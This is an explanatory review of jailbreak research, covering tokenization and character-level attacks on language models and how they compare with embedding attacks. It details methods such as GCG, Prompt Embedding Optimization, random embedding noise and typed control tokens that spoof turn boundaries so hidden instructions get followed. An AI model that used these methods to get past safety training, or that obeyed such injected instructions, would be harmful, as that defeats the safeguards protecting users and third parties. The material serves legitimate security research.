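# Unusual tokenizations and character edits as attacks on language models, and how much of the power of embedding attacks they recover

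## What does a language model receive when someone types a prompt?

Tokenization attacks and character-level attacks are two ways of getting a language model to answer requests that its developers trained it to refuse. Both change how a prompt is split into tokens, the pieces of text that make up the model's fixed vocabulary. Normally, a separate program called the tokenizer splits the text, and the model then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and computes with those vectors. A tokenization attack keeps the text the same but splits it differently than the tokenizer would. A character-level attack changes a few characters, sometimes invisible ones, so that the tokenizer itself splits the text in an unusual way.

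An attacker who can set the embedding vectors to any values usually gets past safety training more often than one who can only swap ordinary tokens. Unusual tokenizations and character edits fall somewhere between the two, and how much of the difference they recover is an open question.

### From characters to vectors

A computer stores text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an unaccented English letter takes one byte, so "cat" is stored as 99, 97, 116. An "é" takes two bytes and most emoji take four.

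The tokenizer then groups the bytes into tokens. Suppose its vocabulary is c, a, t, at, ca and cat, with the token IDs 0 to 5 in that order. It turns "cat" into one token, and the model receives only the number 5. The model then looks up row 5 in a table that has one row of numbers for each token ID. That row is the token's embedding. In Llama 2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta on which researchers have tried many of these attacks, the table has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers each.

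The lookup replaces each token with a vector, so the model receives no letters. If "cat" arrived as the two tokens "c" and "at", the model would receive rows 0 and 3 in successive positions instead of row 5. It could connect those two vectors with the animal only through what it learned in training.

A chatbot's software places the typed text in a longer prompt that includes standing instructions and markers for whose turn it is, as Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The model then assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks a token, appends it and runs the model again, until the reply is complete.

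### How byte-pair encoding makes the tokens

Nearly all current models get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, or BPE, which began in 1994 as a compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to text so that a translation system with a limited vocabulary could handle words absent from its training data.

The learning stage starts with single symbols as tokens. It counts every adjacent pair of tokens in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and records the merge. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. Today's tokenizers generally start from bytes rather than the characters that Sennrich and colleagues used.

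The toy vocabulary above could come from a text that contains "at" six times, "ca" (short for "circa") four times and "cat" three times. The pair a+t occurs nine times and c+a seven times, so the first merge makes "at". Now "cat" consists of c and at, so c+a occurs only in "ca", four times. The pair c+at occurs three times, so the second merge makes "ca" and the third makes "cat".

To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the merges in the order it learned them. For "cat", it starts with c, a, t. The first merge joins "a" and "t", giving c, at. The second merge joins "c" and "a", but it no longer applies because the "a" is now part of "at". The third joins "c" and "at" into "cat". The same procedure can encode words that weren't in the training data. In an example from Sennrich and colleagues, merges learned from a dictionary of "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider"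 encode the unseen word "lower" as "low" and "er".

A merge adds a token to the vocabulary without deleting any, so "ca" and the single letters stay even though the tokenizer never uses them for "cat". The single bytes have to stay. *Tokenisation via Convex Relaxations* (Tempus, Whittington and colleagues, 2026) requires this in its definition of a tokenizer because it guarantees that every possible string has at least one valid segmentation.

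### One string, many tokenizations

With the small pieces still there, "cat" has four tokenizations:

- [cat]
- [c, at]
- [ca, t]
- [c, a, t]

The first is the canonical tokenization, the one sequence that the tokenizer returns for this string. The other three are non-canonical. They spell the same string with tokens from the same vocabulary, but the tokenizer never returns those sequences.

A string of n characters has n−1 gaps between characters, and each gap can be cut or left uncut, so there are 2^(n−1) possible segmentations. *PBoS* (2020) states this as a proposition about words. (If a tokenizer can cut inside characters that take several bytes, n should count bytes.) For a real tokenizer, this is an upper limit, because every piece must also be in the vocabulary. "Cat" reaches the limit of four only because the toy vocabulary contains every run of letters in it; without "ca" there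 would be three. The number of tokenizations still grows very quickly with the length of the string. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* that the paper's abstract has more than 10^267 tokenizations under Llama 2's vocabulary.

The canonical tokenization of a word may not split it in a natural way. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the example of "penguin", which Llama 3's tokenizer splits into "p" and "enguin", although "peng" and "uin" are also in its vocabulary. BPE tokenizers commonly attach a space to the word after it, so "cat" with a space in front can be a different token from "cat" without one. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to split the version with the space.

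The distinction matters for safety because of the training data. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) describes language models as trained exclusively on canonical tokenizations. That is a fair description of most models, though a few developers have mixed in random splits using BPE-dropout, a technique that randomly skips some merges.

### Safety training and refusal

A model trained only on web text will continue almost any prompt. Developers then fine-tune it, and *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic method as further training on harmful queries paired with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up only about 5% of the examples, and the model then answered about 95% of toxic prompts safely. Developers usually add a second stage that rewards the model for answers that people, or a model standing in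 for them, prefer.

Safety training can have a shallow effect. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the chat version of Llama 2-7B, and 96.1% of its replies opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful output 68.6% of the time. When they forced its replies to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate fell to 2.1%. So, at least in the models they tested, a large part of refusal depends on the first few words of the reply, and most automated attacks target those words. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that OpenAI later trained GPT-5 to give safe partial answers where its predecessor o3 had been trained to refuse outright.

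### How researchers score an attack

Attacks are usually measured by their attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a response judged harmful. The rate depends on how many tries the attacker gets, because a request normally counts as a success if any one response succeeds. In an example from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), an attacker with a 1% chance of success on each independent try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries. The rate also depends on who or what judges the responses.

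The way to judge whether an attack succeeded that takes the least compute is to check the response against a list of phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) uses 29 phrases and counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of them. The list includes "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", but also "illegal", "OpenAI" and "Hello!". Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, point out that this method counts gibberish as a success and a fully compliant answer as a failure if it happens to use a listed word.

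The alternative is a judge model, a second language model that reads the request and the response and grades them. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wrote the grading scheme that much of this literature uses. The judge decides whether the response is a refusal (1 or 0) and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the StrongREJECT score is

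score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A non-refusal with ratings of 4 and 3 scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625. A refusal and a cheerful reply with no content both score 0.

Souly and colleagues checked several scoring methods against human raters on 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching scored responses 0.484 too high on average, while StrongREJECT was off by 0.012. Phrase matching also tended to rank the attacks in the opposite order to the human raters, with a rank correlation of −0.39, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT. Part of the reason is that attacks that suppress refusals also tend to make answers worse. When Souly and colleagues ran 37 attacks on Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its safety training, the attacks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to give the worst answers. This is a concern for results on scrambled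 tokens, where a model may fail to refuse simply because it can't follow the request.

Nguyen and colleagues show how much the two kinds of score can differ. They used 50 harmful requests, had the model Qwen3-30B judge the responses using StrongREJECT's instructions, and counted any score above 0.5 as a success.

| Attack | Target model | Success by phrase list | Success by judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
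| Translation into rarely used languages | mean of three models | 96.0% | 2.7% |
| GCG (explained below) | Llama 2-7B | 34% | 18% |
| Persuasive rewording | Vicuna-7B | 92% | 100% |
| Plain request, asked 100 times | Llama 2-7B | 100% | 50% |

In the translation case, 31 of 50 responses from Vicuna, an open chat model, were counted as successes even though they only translated the request back into English. With persuasive rewording, the phrase list made the opposite error and counted a few compliant answers as failures because they contained a listed phrase. The judge model has not been validated on these responses either, although an informal reading by hand of the responses to repeated plain requests put the success rate at about 42%, much closer to the judge's 50% than to the list's 100%. The phrase list and the judge model measure different things, so subtracting one success rate from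 the other reveals little about the attacks. An average StrongREJECT score is also hard to compare with a success rate, because an average of 0.3 could mean full compliance with three requests in ten or weak compliance with all of them.

### Attacks on the vectors and attacks on the tokens

An embedding attack skips the tokenizer and the embedding table. Schwinn and colleagues leave the model's weights unchanged, append a few extra vectors after those of the request, and adjust the numbers in them until the model is likely to begin its reply by agreeing to the request. Each adjustment follows the rule e ← e − α · sign(∇L), where e is the appended vectors and L measures how unlikely the desired opening is. The gradient, ∇L, gives the direction in which L rises, and the rule moves every number by a small fixed step α in the opposite direction. Schwinn and colleagues set no limit on how far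 the vectors can move. The resulting vectors generally match no row of the table, so they correspond to no token and no typed text can produce them.

A token-substitution attack can choose which tokens to insert, usually as a suffix to the prompt, but every position must hold an existing row of the embedding table. This turns a smooth optimization problem into a search over combinations of tokens, which is probably why such attacks succeed less often than embedding attacks. The size of the gap varies greatly with the model and the judge.

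The standard token-substitution attack is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. For a harmless request such as "Describe a cat", its target would be a reply that begins "Sure, here is a description of a cat". GCG appends 20 placeholder tokens to the request and tries to make that opening more probable by changing one token at a time. With Llama 2's vocabulary there are 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 possible single swaps, far too many to test at every step. GCG therefore uses a gradient to estimate roughly how much each swap would help, and shortlists the 256 most promising tokens for each position. It draws 512 swaps at random from the shortlists, runs the model on each to measure the true effect, keeps the best one, and repeats the process. Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps.

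### Between the two

A tokenization attack splits the same string into different tokens. For example, it sends "cat" as [ca, t] or [c, a, t], which requires a way to give the model token IDs directly. A character-level attack edits the string and leaves the tokenizer unchanged, so ordinary typing is enough. If someone types "caat" into the toy tokenizer, the first merge gives [c, a, at], the second gives [ca, at], and the third doesn't apply. The typo puts the tokens "ca" and "at" side by side, which the correct spelling never does.

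Both attacks use only rows already in the table, so in that respect they have no more freedom than GCG. They change which tokens appear together. In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh and colleagues suspect that safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly for canonical tokenizations and those close to them. If so, splitting a request in an unusual way could leave the model able to understand it but less likely to refuse it.

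## Which inputs can each kind of attacker produce?

Someone using a chat website can send a model only text. Some programming interfaces also accept token IDs, and someone who has downloaded the model's weights can set the embedding vectors directly. Each level of access allows a larger set of inputs than the one before.

### Three nested sets

The smallest set of inputs contains the reachable token sequences, which are those the tokenizer returns for some string. A larger set contains every sequence of tokens from the vocabulary. The largest contains every sequence of vectors, including vectors that don't correspond to any token.

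Typed text cannot produce every token sequence, as the toy vocabulary from the previous section (c, a, t, at, ca, cat) shows. Six tokens make 36 sequences of length two, and typing can produce 32 of them. The exceptions are [c, a], [a, t], [c, at] and [ca, t], because the tokenizer joins the letters of each pair into one token. Typing also cannot produce any longer sequence that contains one of these pairs.

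The set of possible inputs grows far more in the step from tokens to vectors. In Llama 2-7B, a token sequence puts one of 32,000 vectors at each position, while an embedding attack can put any vector of 4,096 numbers there.

| Set of inputs | Example | Attacks that use it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable token sequences | [ca, at], from typing "caat" | Character-level attacks | Any text box |
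| All token sequences | [ca, t] | Tokenization attacks; GCG, unless it filters its candidates | An interface that accepts token IDs |
| All vector sequences | A vector halfway between the rows for "ca" and "t" | Embedding attacks | The weights, or a server that accepts vectors |

Because the sets are nested, the best possible attack with vectors is at least as strong as the best with tokens, which is at least as strong as the best with typed text. But real searches don't always cover the whole set or find the best input in it. GCG normally tries only tokens made of ASCII characters (unaccented letters, digits and common punctuation), and the improved version in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) keeps this restriction. The restriction excludes the look-alike and invisible characters that a character-level attack can use, even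 though anyone can paste those into a text box. So a character-level attack could beat GCG on some requests despite having fewer inputs available in principle.

### The round-trip test

To find out whether a token sequence v is reachable, turn it into text and tokenize the text again. The sequence is reachable exactly when

encode(decode(v)) = v

Here "decode" joins the spellings of the tokens into a string, and "encode" is the tokenizer. *FragToken* (2026), which studies how to make a model's replies use more tokens than they need, defines non-canonical sequences by the same comparison.

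The sequence [ca, at] decodes to "caat", the typo from the previous section. The tokenizer turns "caat" back into the same sequence, so [ca, at] passes.

The sequence [ca, t] fails because it decodes to "cat", which the tokenizer turns into [cat] instead. No other string could produce [ca, t], because a token sequence decodes to only one string.

The same reasoning applies to every non-canonical tokenization of a prompt. It decodes to the prompt, which the tokenizer then encodes as the canonical tokenization, so typing can't produce it. A character-level attack always passes this round-trip check because the tokenizer itself produced the sequence.

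A natural-looking split has no advantage in this test. With Llama 3's tokenizer, [p, enguin] passes and [peng, uin] fails.

The comparison has to use token IDs, because two tokens can have the same spelling. Geh and colleagues point out that in Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google, IDs 330 and 235317 both spell "q". Swapping one for the other changes the vector the model receives but not the text or where it is split. They count 8,381 such pairs in Gemma 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3. Llama 3 has only about 128,000 tokens, so many of them must share a spelling with several others. These are probably fragments of multi-byte characters, which software tends to display as the same replacement symbol. A fragment isn't valid text without the character's other bytes, so sequences that leave a character incomplete also can't be produced by entering text.

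### GCG's filter and the boundary problem

GCG swaps tokens freely, so many of the suffixes it considers turn into different tokens when decoded to text and encoded again. If an attacker sends one of these suffixes as text, the model doesn't receive the tokens that GCG optimized. Common implementations therefore discard any candidate whose token IDs change in this round trip.

These filters have usually checked the suffix alone, but a tokenizer can also merge characters across the boundary between the request and the suffix. Suppose the request ends in "ca" and GCG produces the suffix [t, c]. The suffix alone decodes to "tc", which re-encodes to [t, c], so it passes the filter. But the full text ends in "catc", which the tokenizer turns into [cat, c], so the model never receives the suffix's separate "t" token. Characters can also merge where the suffix meets the text that the chat software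 adds after it.

*AdversariaLLM* (Beyer et al., 2025), a toolbox for testing attacks, solves this by tokenizing the whole conversation and checking the full sequence. On 750,000 candidates from 3,000 GCG runs, its filter removed 56.4%, while the filter in nanoGCG, an existing implementation, removed 54.7%. The difference affected 94% of the runs. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that had passed nanoGCG's filter were unreachable.

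The boundary errors are a small part of the problem, since both filters removed more than half of the candidates. Losses this large are plausible because a suffix of 20 tokens has 19 joins, and one bad join makes the suffix unreachable. If each join had an independent 4% chance of being bad, 54% of suffixes would fail.

Beyer and colleagues also corrected other tokenization errors, including misplaced whitespace and wrong end-of-turn tokens. Together with the filter, these corrections raised the attack success rate by up to 28% on some models, with the same weights, requests and attack. They don't say whether the 28% is a relative increase or percentage points. They illustrate the gain with GCG against Llama 2-7B on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, excluding its copyright questions. They don't report the filter's effect separately, so the other corrections may account for most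 of the gain.

Errors like these can make the embedding gap look larger or smaller than it is. If tokenization bugs weaken GCG, the gap looks larger. If researchers count suffixes that work only as token IDs, the gap looks smaller than it is for an attacker who can only enter text, because those suffixes don't work when typed.

### Which interfaces accept tokens or vectors?

Chat websites and most programming interfaces for closed models accept text. The provider's software joins the caller's messages into one prompt and tokenizes it without showing the caller the tokens. Often the caller can't see the output tokens either. In *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) found that the services for Gemini, Claude and one of the GPT models they tested returned a reply's text and token count, but not the tokens.

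One exception has been OpenAI's older Completions interface, which accepts a prompt as an array of token IDs. OpenAI labelled it "legacy" in 2023 and had no plans to release new models on it. The current reference names only three models for it (gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, davinci-002 and babbage-002). OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for all three. By mid-November, OpenAI no longer listed them among its upcoming shutdowns, so they have presumably been shut down.

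Companies that host open-weight models are more permissive, and some accept token IDs directly. In Fireworks AI's *Create Completion*, the prompt can be an array of integers, meant for text that the caller has already tokenized. In Fireworks AI's *Create Chat Completion*, if the caller supplies token IDs, the service ignores the ordinary messages and leaves both the chat template and the tokenization to the caller. Wafer, another host, has an endpoint that takes token IDs for models such as GLM-5.1.

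People who run their own servers have the same option. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, gives a short example in *Token Generation Client*. The client tokenizes the question "How many countries are in the EU?" on the user's machine and sends the server only the IDs, so the server has no text to compare them with.

vLLM can accept vectors too. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* describes an option that lets callers mix their own vectors with ordinary text in a chat message. The operator has to switch it on, and the documentation advises doing so only for trusted users. The stated reason is that vectors of the wrong shape may crash the server; it doesn't mention attacks on safety training.

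### When does token-ID access matter?

Anyone with the weights can run all three kinds of attack and has little reason to choose a weaker one. Token-ID access therefore matters mainly to people who can use a model but can't run it themselves or can't get its weights.

A model's size can prevent an attacker from running it, even when its weights are public. The example model in the Fireworks AI documentation is a version of Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, and few people own hardware that can run it. Customers can send non-canonical tokens to the hosted copy, but the documented prompt formats don't include vectors. A company might also fine-tune a model, keep the weights private and run it on a server that accepts token IDs. An outsider could then attempt a tokenization attack but not an embedding attack.

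An attacker who can submit tokens directly still needs a way to choose among the possible tokenizations. The search that Geh and colleagues use relies on the model's probabilities for a chosen reply, which many closed services don't reveal. The host can also block the attack by accepting only text or by retokenizing the input.

Tokenization attacks are useful to researchers regardless of who can carry them out. They leave the text of the request unchanged, so a change in how often the model refuses must come from the tokens. GCG and typos change the text as well, which makes it harder to tell whether the text or the tokens caused the difference.

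### Models that write non-canonical tokens themselves

Unusual tokenizations can also enter a model's context through its own replies. A model chooses one token ID at a time and doesn't have to follow the tokenizer's merge rules. After writing "ca", a model with the toy vocabulary could pick "t" and produce [ca, t]. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) notes that models give some probability to an exponential number of such sequences, although none could appear in training text prepared by the tokenizer.

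Chatzi and colleagues asked several models to translate, spell-check or rephrase short Wikipedia texts, ran each prompt 100 times, and searched for replies with identical text but different token counts. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced the same German translation of a sentence about a Brazilian river with 26 tokens in one run and 28 in another, because it split "südöstlichen" and "Brasilien" differently.

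For German, such differences appeared in every model tested except Gemini, which still produced a few non-canonical replies (under 1%). The differences were more common in less widely used languages. With Turkish and Swahili, at least 7% of prompts led one OpenAI model to return the same text with different token counts.

While the model is still writing, its earlier tokens stay in its context unchanged. Chatzi and colleagues found that after an OpenAI model split a word non-canonically, it usually repeated that split when the word came up again. Once the reply is finished, chat software normally stores it as text and tokenizes it again for the next turn, which removes the unusual split. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* gives the example of "HAVING", which a model may write as [H, AVING] and the tokenizer then turns into [HAV, ING].

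This change is a problem for reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts at a task and needs the exact tokens the model chose. As *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) explains, tokenizing the text again may not recover them, because different token sequences can decode to the same text. One remedy, which LMSYS (2026) calls "Token-In-Token-Out", is to train on the exact token sequence the model read and wrote. *ProRL Agent* (2026) does this by keeping the original IDs of earlier replies and tokenizing only new messages. vLLM now returns token IDs on request for the same purpose.

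This method keeps non-canonical tokens in the context from one turn to the next. Training this way probably exposes models to a small number of them, which is another exception to the rule that models learn only from canonical text. It is unclear whether this exposure makes the models harder to attack.

An attacker with only a text box gains little from this route. They might persuade the model to write some unusual tokens, but they would have little control over which ones, and their own request would still arrive in canonical form. *FragToken* produces non-canonical replies much more persistently, but it requires fine-tuning the model and is designed to raise running costs. A provider can also prevent such replies altogether by restricting each generation step to tokens that keep the sequence canonical. Chatzi and colleagues do this and report similar speed and task performance.

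### Control tokens that people can type

An attacker who can only send text may still be able to produce control tokens. Chat software uses these tokens to mark where each turn begins and ends, who is speaking, and which text came from a tool such as a search engine. Each control token has a spelling, which the developers of open-weight models publish. If a user's message contains that spelling, the tokenizer may convert it into the control token itself, and the model receives a turn boundary identical to one the chat software inserted.

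Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, tested 256 chat tokenizers from among the most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub. By default, all 256 converted the typed spelling of a control token into the token itself. The usual remedy is a setting that makes the tokenizer treat these spellings as ordinary text, but 56.6% of the tokenizers remained vulnerable with it on. The setting covers only tokens that the developer has registered as "special", and many developers leave out the markers for tool calls and reasoning. With the setting on, 84.7% of Qwen's 59 tokenizers remained vulnerable, compared with none of the 16 from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

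These settings also affect the round-trip test. A sequence with a control token in the user's message can pass if the tokenizer converts the typed spelling into that token, but it fails if the tokenizer splits the spelling into ordinary tokens. Researchers therefore need to know which tokenizer the provider uses and how the provider has configured it to determine what a text-only attacker can send.

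Yang and colleagues also measured how much control tokens contribute to an attack. They hid an instruction in text that five models were supposed to treat as data, and checked whether the models followed it. The attack succeeded 62.4% of the time with no marker, 92.8% with a fake turn boundary spelled out in ordinary tokens, and 99.9% with real control tokens. Most of the increase therefore came from making ordinary text look like a boundary.

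The control tokens mattered more when the system message told the model to treat the user's text as data. With that message, the hidden instruction succeeded on Llama 3.1-8B 4.1% of the time without a marker, 50.0% with an imitation boundary and 98.3% with real control tokens. These experiments tested whether models follow hidden instructions, so the results can't be used to estimate success rates on harmful requests.

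Yang and colleagues' solution is to tokenize messages with an encoder that has no spellings for control tokens, so typed text cannot produce them. This does not protect against a caller who sends token IDs directly.

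## How much stronger are embedding attacks than token attacks?

Embedding attacks succeed more often than token-substitution attacks in most tests that use the same models, requests and judge. The difference between the two success rates is the embedding gap. If an embedding attack succeeds on 70% of requests and GCG on 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points. A third attack that succeeds on 40% closes 10 of those points, so its recovered share is one quarter. Published gaps range from below zero to more than 60 points, depending on which attacks researchers compare, how long each search runs and who judges the replies.

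### The embedding attack as an optimization problem

Let y be the opening that the attacker wants, such as "Sure, here is a description of a cat", and let e be the appended vectors. The attack looks for the e that minimizes

L(e) = −log p(y | request, e)

Here p is the probability that the model begins its reply with y, which is the product of the probabilities of y's tokens. If an opening has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, then p is 0.36 and the loss is about 1.02. Vectors that raise the three probabilities to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 reduce the loss to about 0.17.

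Schwinn and colleagues lower the loss by taking 200 of the signed steps described earlier, each of size 0.001, so no coordinate of an appended vector can end up more than 0.2 from its starting value. Each step changes every appended vector, whereas GCG changes a single token per step. The embedding attack needed only nine steps on average to produce an affirmative reply.

### The 2024 figures for Llama 2

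Schwinn and colleagues reported a cumulative success rate of 100% on the chat version of Llama 2-7B for an attack with 20 appended vectors. They generated a reply at every tenth step, or 20 per request, and counted the request as a success if any of the 20 passed a phrase-list check. When they scored only the reply from the first step at which the attack triggered the target opening, the rate was 68.5%. For comparison, they cited the 56% that Zou and colleagues had reported for GCG.

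Subtracting GCG's 56% from these two rates gives gaps of 44 and 12.5 points for the same attack on the same model. The GCG figure is uncertain too. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) cites 88% for Llama 2 from the same 2023 paper, which would shrink the larger gap to 12 points and make the smaller one negative. On Vicuna there was almost no gap, since GCG had already reached 99%.

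The cumulative measure favours whichever attack has more replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of judge models, warns that sampling many replies gives the judge more chances to mistake a harmless one for a harmful one. If a judge made that mistake 2% of the time, independently for each reply, it would wrongly count an attack as successful on about a third of requests after 20 replies.

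Schwinn and colleagues also supplied the target opening of the response and scored the 100 tokens that followed it. In the usual GCG evaluation, the model has to write the opening itself. Refusal depends heavily on those first words, so supplying them may account for part of the embedding attack's success. These figures show that embedding attacks work, but they are a poor measure of how much stronger they are than token attacks.

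### A comparison on equal terms

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, ran embedding and token attacks on the same four models with the same requests, 520 from AdvBench (introduced by Zou and colleagues) and 320 from HarmBench. They used the same sampling settings for every final reply. A reply counted as harmful only if two judge models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both classified it as harmful.

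One of the embedding attacks was Schwinn and colleagues' method of appending vectors. The other was new. Prompt Embedding Optimization, or PEO, appends nothing and adjusts the vectors of the prompt itself. Schwinn and colleagues had avoided this because they feared that it would make the replies worse. PEO adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the distance between the vectors and their original values:

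L(E) = −log p(y | E) + λ‖E − E₀‖²

E₀ contains the prompt's original vectors, E contains the adjusted vectors, and λ is 0.0001. The vectors moved so little that the nearest row of the embedding table at every position was still the original token's row.

The token attack in the table is nanoGCG, a version of GCG that optimizes a separate suffix for each request. Success rates are percentages, and gaps are in percentage points, calculated from the unrounded rates.

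| Requests | Model | PEO | Appended vectors | nanoGCG | Gap with PEO | Gap with appended vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Vicuna-7B | 79 | 46 | 29 | 50 | 17 |
| AdvBench | Llama 2-7B | 72 | 49 | 38 | 34 | 12 |
| AdvBench | Qwen3-4B | 73 | 18 | 8 | 64 | 10 |
| AdvBench | Llama 3.2-3B | 76 | 18 | 23 | 52 | −5 |
| HarmBench | Vicuna-7B | 50 | 33 | 22 | 28 | 12 |
| HarmBench | Llama 2-7B | 46 | 39 | 26 | 19 | 13 |
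| HarmBench | Qwen3-4B | 38 | 24 | 7 | 31 | 17 |
| HarmBench | Llama 3.2-3B | 50 | 17 | 19 | 31 | −3 |

PEO beat nanoGCG in all eight cases, and still did when Li and colleagues used either judge alone or counted a reply as harmful if at least one judge did. Appended vectors beat nanoGCG in six cases and lost slightly on Llama 3.2 with both sets of requests. The 95% confidence intervals overlap in those two cases, so the losses may be due to chance.

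PEO was less constrained than the appended vectors because it could change every position in the prompt. Li and colleagues also allowed it up to four passes of 100 steps per request, while the other attacks had one pass each. Whenever a reply contained a listed refusal phrase, they ran PEO again from the original vectors with a longer target. For the cat request, the second target would add a colon and the start of a numbered list to the original opening, which pushes the model to begin the actual answer.

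Li and colleagues score each pass only with a phrase list. On AdvBench, the first pass alone scored 48% on Vicuna and 22% on Llama 2, well below nanoGCG's 81% and 55%. It beat nanoGCG on the other two models, by 19% to 15% on Qwen3 and 62% to 48% on Llama 3.2. The later passes added 19 to 38 points. The phrase list probably understates the first pass, since the complete PEO attack scored lower with it than with the judges on three of the four models. Even so, the extra passes clearly account for some of PEO's lead, and a fair estimate of the gap would require giving nanoGCG several attempts too.

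The choice of judge can change which attack comes out ahead. On AdvBench, appended vectors beat nanoGCG on Llama 3.2 by 34 points when scored with the phrase list, but lost by 5 when scored with the two judge models. The vectors stopped the model from refusing, but the replies seldom contained the requested content. On Vicuna, the list erred in nanoGCG's favor, putting PEO 11 points behind it where the judge models put PEO 50 points ahead. For example, the list counted a nanoGCG reply that repeated "xd" for 256 tokens as a success.

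### Better token attacks and larger budgets

The gap also depends on which token attack is used for comparison. Li and colleagues tested a second one, BEAST, which builds a suffix one token at a time, keeping the most promising candidates at each step. BEAST was usually weaker than nanoGCG, but it reached 44% on Vicuna with HarmBench requests. PEO's lead there is 6 points over BEAST, compared with 28 over nanoGCG, and appended vectors score 10 points below BEAST.

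Researchers have also kept improving GCG. *SlotGCG* (2026) places the extra tokens among the words of the request instead of only at the end. On Llama 2-7B, this raised the success rate of GCG from 52% to 80%, and that of an improved version, I-GCG, from 62% to 90%. On Qwen 2.5 it made almost no difference. These rates come from a different test, so they can't be compared with PEO's 72%. But changing the tokens' positions added 28 points on Llama 2, nearly as much as the 34-point gap that Li and colleagues measured on that model with AdvBench.

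The success rate of a single token attack also varies widely between models, so the gap between embedding and token attacks on one model is a poor guide to the gap on another. *From Stories to Features* (2026) used Faster-GCG, a quicker version of GCG, on all 520 AdvBench requests. The attack succeeded on 57% of them with Qwen3-8B, 38% with Llama 3.1-8B and 10% with Gemma 2-9B.

Token attacks, like embedding attacks, succeed more often when given more attempts. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) combined GCG with five other attacks that produce text. They tried all 727 candidate prompts the six attacks generated per request and counted a success if any one worked. These included all 250 of GCG's intermediate suffixes instead of only the last. The six attacks took 1,731 seconds per request on one high-end graphics processor, while an embedding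 attack took about 5 seconds.

Attacks that run for the same number of steps can therefore use different amounts of time and computation. An attacker could run the embedding attack about 350 times in the time that the six text attacks need for one request. *AdversariaLLM* records the number of model runs, the elapsed time and the amount of computation for each attack, and it measures finding a prompt separately from sampling replies to it. No comparison in this section equalizes all of these.

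More optimization can also weaken an embedding attack. *Continuous Embedding Attacks via Clipped Inputs in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the whole prompt with free vectors and optimized them to make the model start its reply with a chosen opening. With 100 vectors, success on a Llama model fell from 72% after 100 steps to 18% after 1,000, as the replies became repetitive. Keeping each number in a vector within a set distance of its average across the vocabulary reduced the problem and, with 40 vectors, raised success after 1,000 steps from 62% to 83%. PEO's penalty on distance probably helps for a similar reason.

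### Newer models

A later comparison, *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller gap. It tested I-GCG and appended vectors on six open-weight models with the 100 requests of JailbreakBench. The researchers sampled 20 replies per request and counted the attack as successful if any reply was harmful. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the replies, and the researchers checked every reply it marked as unsafe.

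| Model | Plain request | I-GCG | Appended vectors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 8 | 44 | 58 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13 | 78 | 95 | 17 |
| Phi-4-mini | 16 | 65 | 75 | 10 |
| GLM-4-9B | 56 | 77 | 88 | 11 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97 | 92 | 100 | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | 99 | 95 | 70 | −25 |

The average gap is about 6 points. However, SmolLM3 and Mistral answered nearly every request without any attack, so an attack could improve little and could easily make their replies worse. Without those two models, the average gap is 13 points, close to what Li and colleagues found for appended vectors on Vicuna and Llama 2.

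Dubey and colleagues also tried an embedding attack without optimization. They added random noise to every vector of the prompt, generated a reply, and repeated this with fresh noise until a reply was harmful. They had first chosen the noise level for each model by testing several on a small sample of requests. The attack succeeded on all 100 requests with all six models. On five of the models, it took no more than 16 tries for any request. On Qwen2.5 it took up to 160, though 93% of requests succeeded within the 20 tries that the other attacks had.

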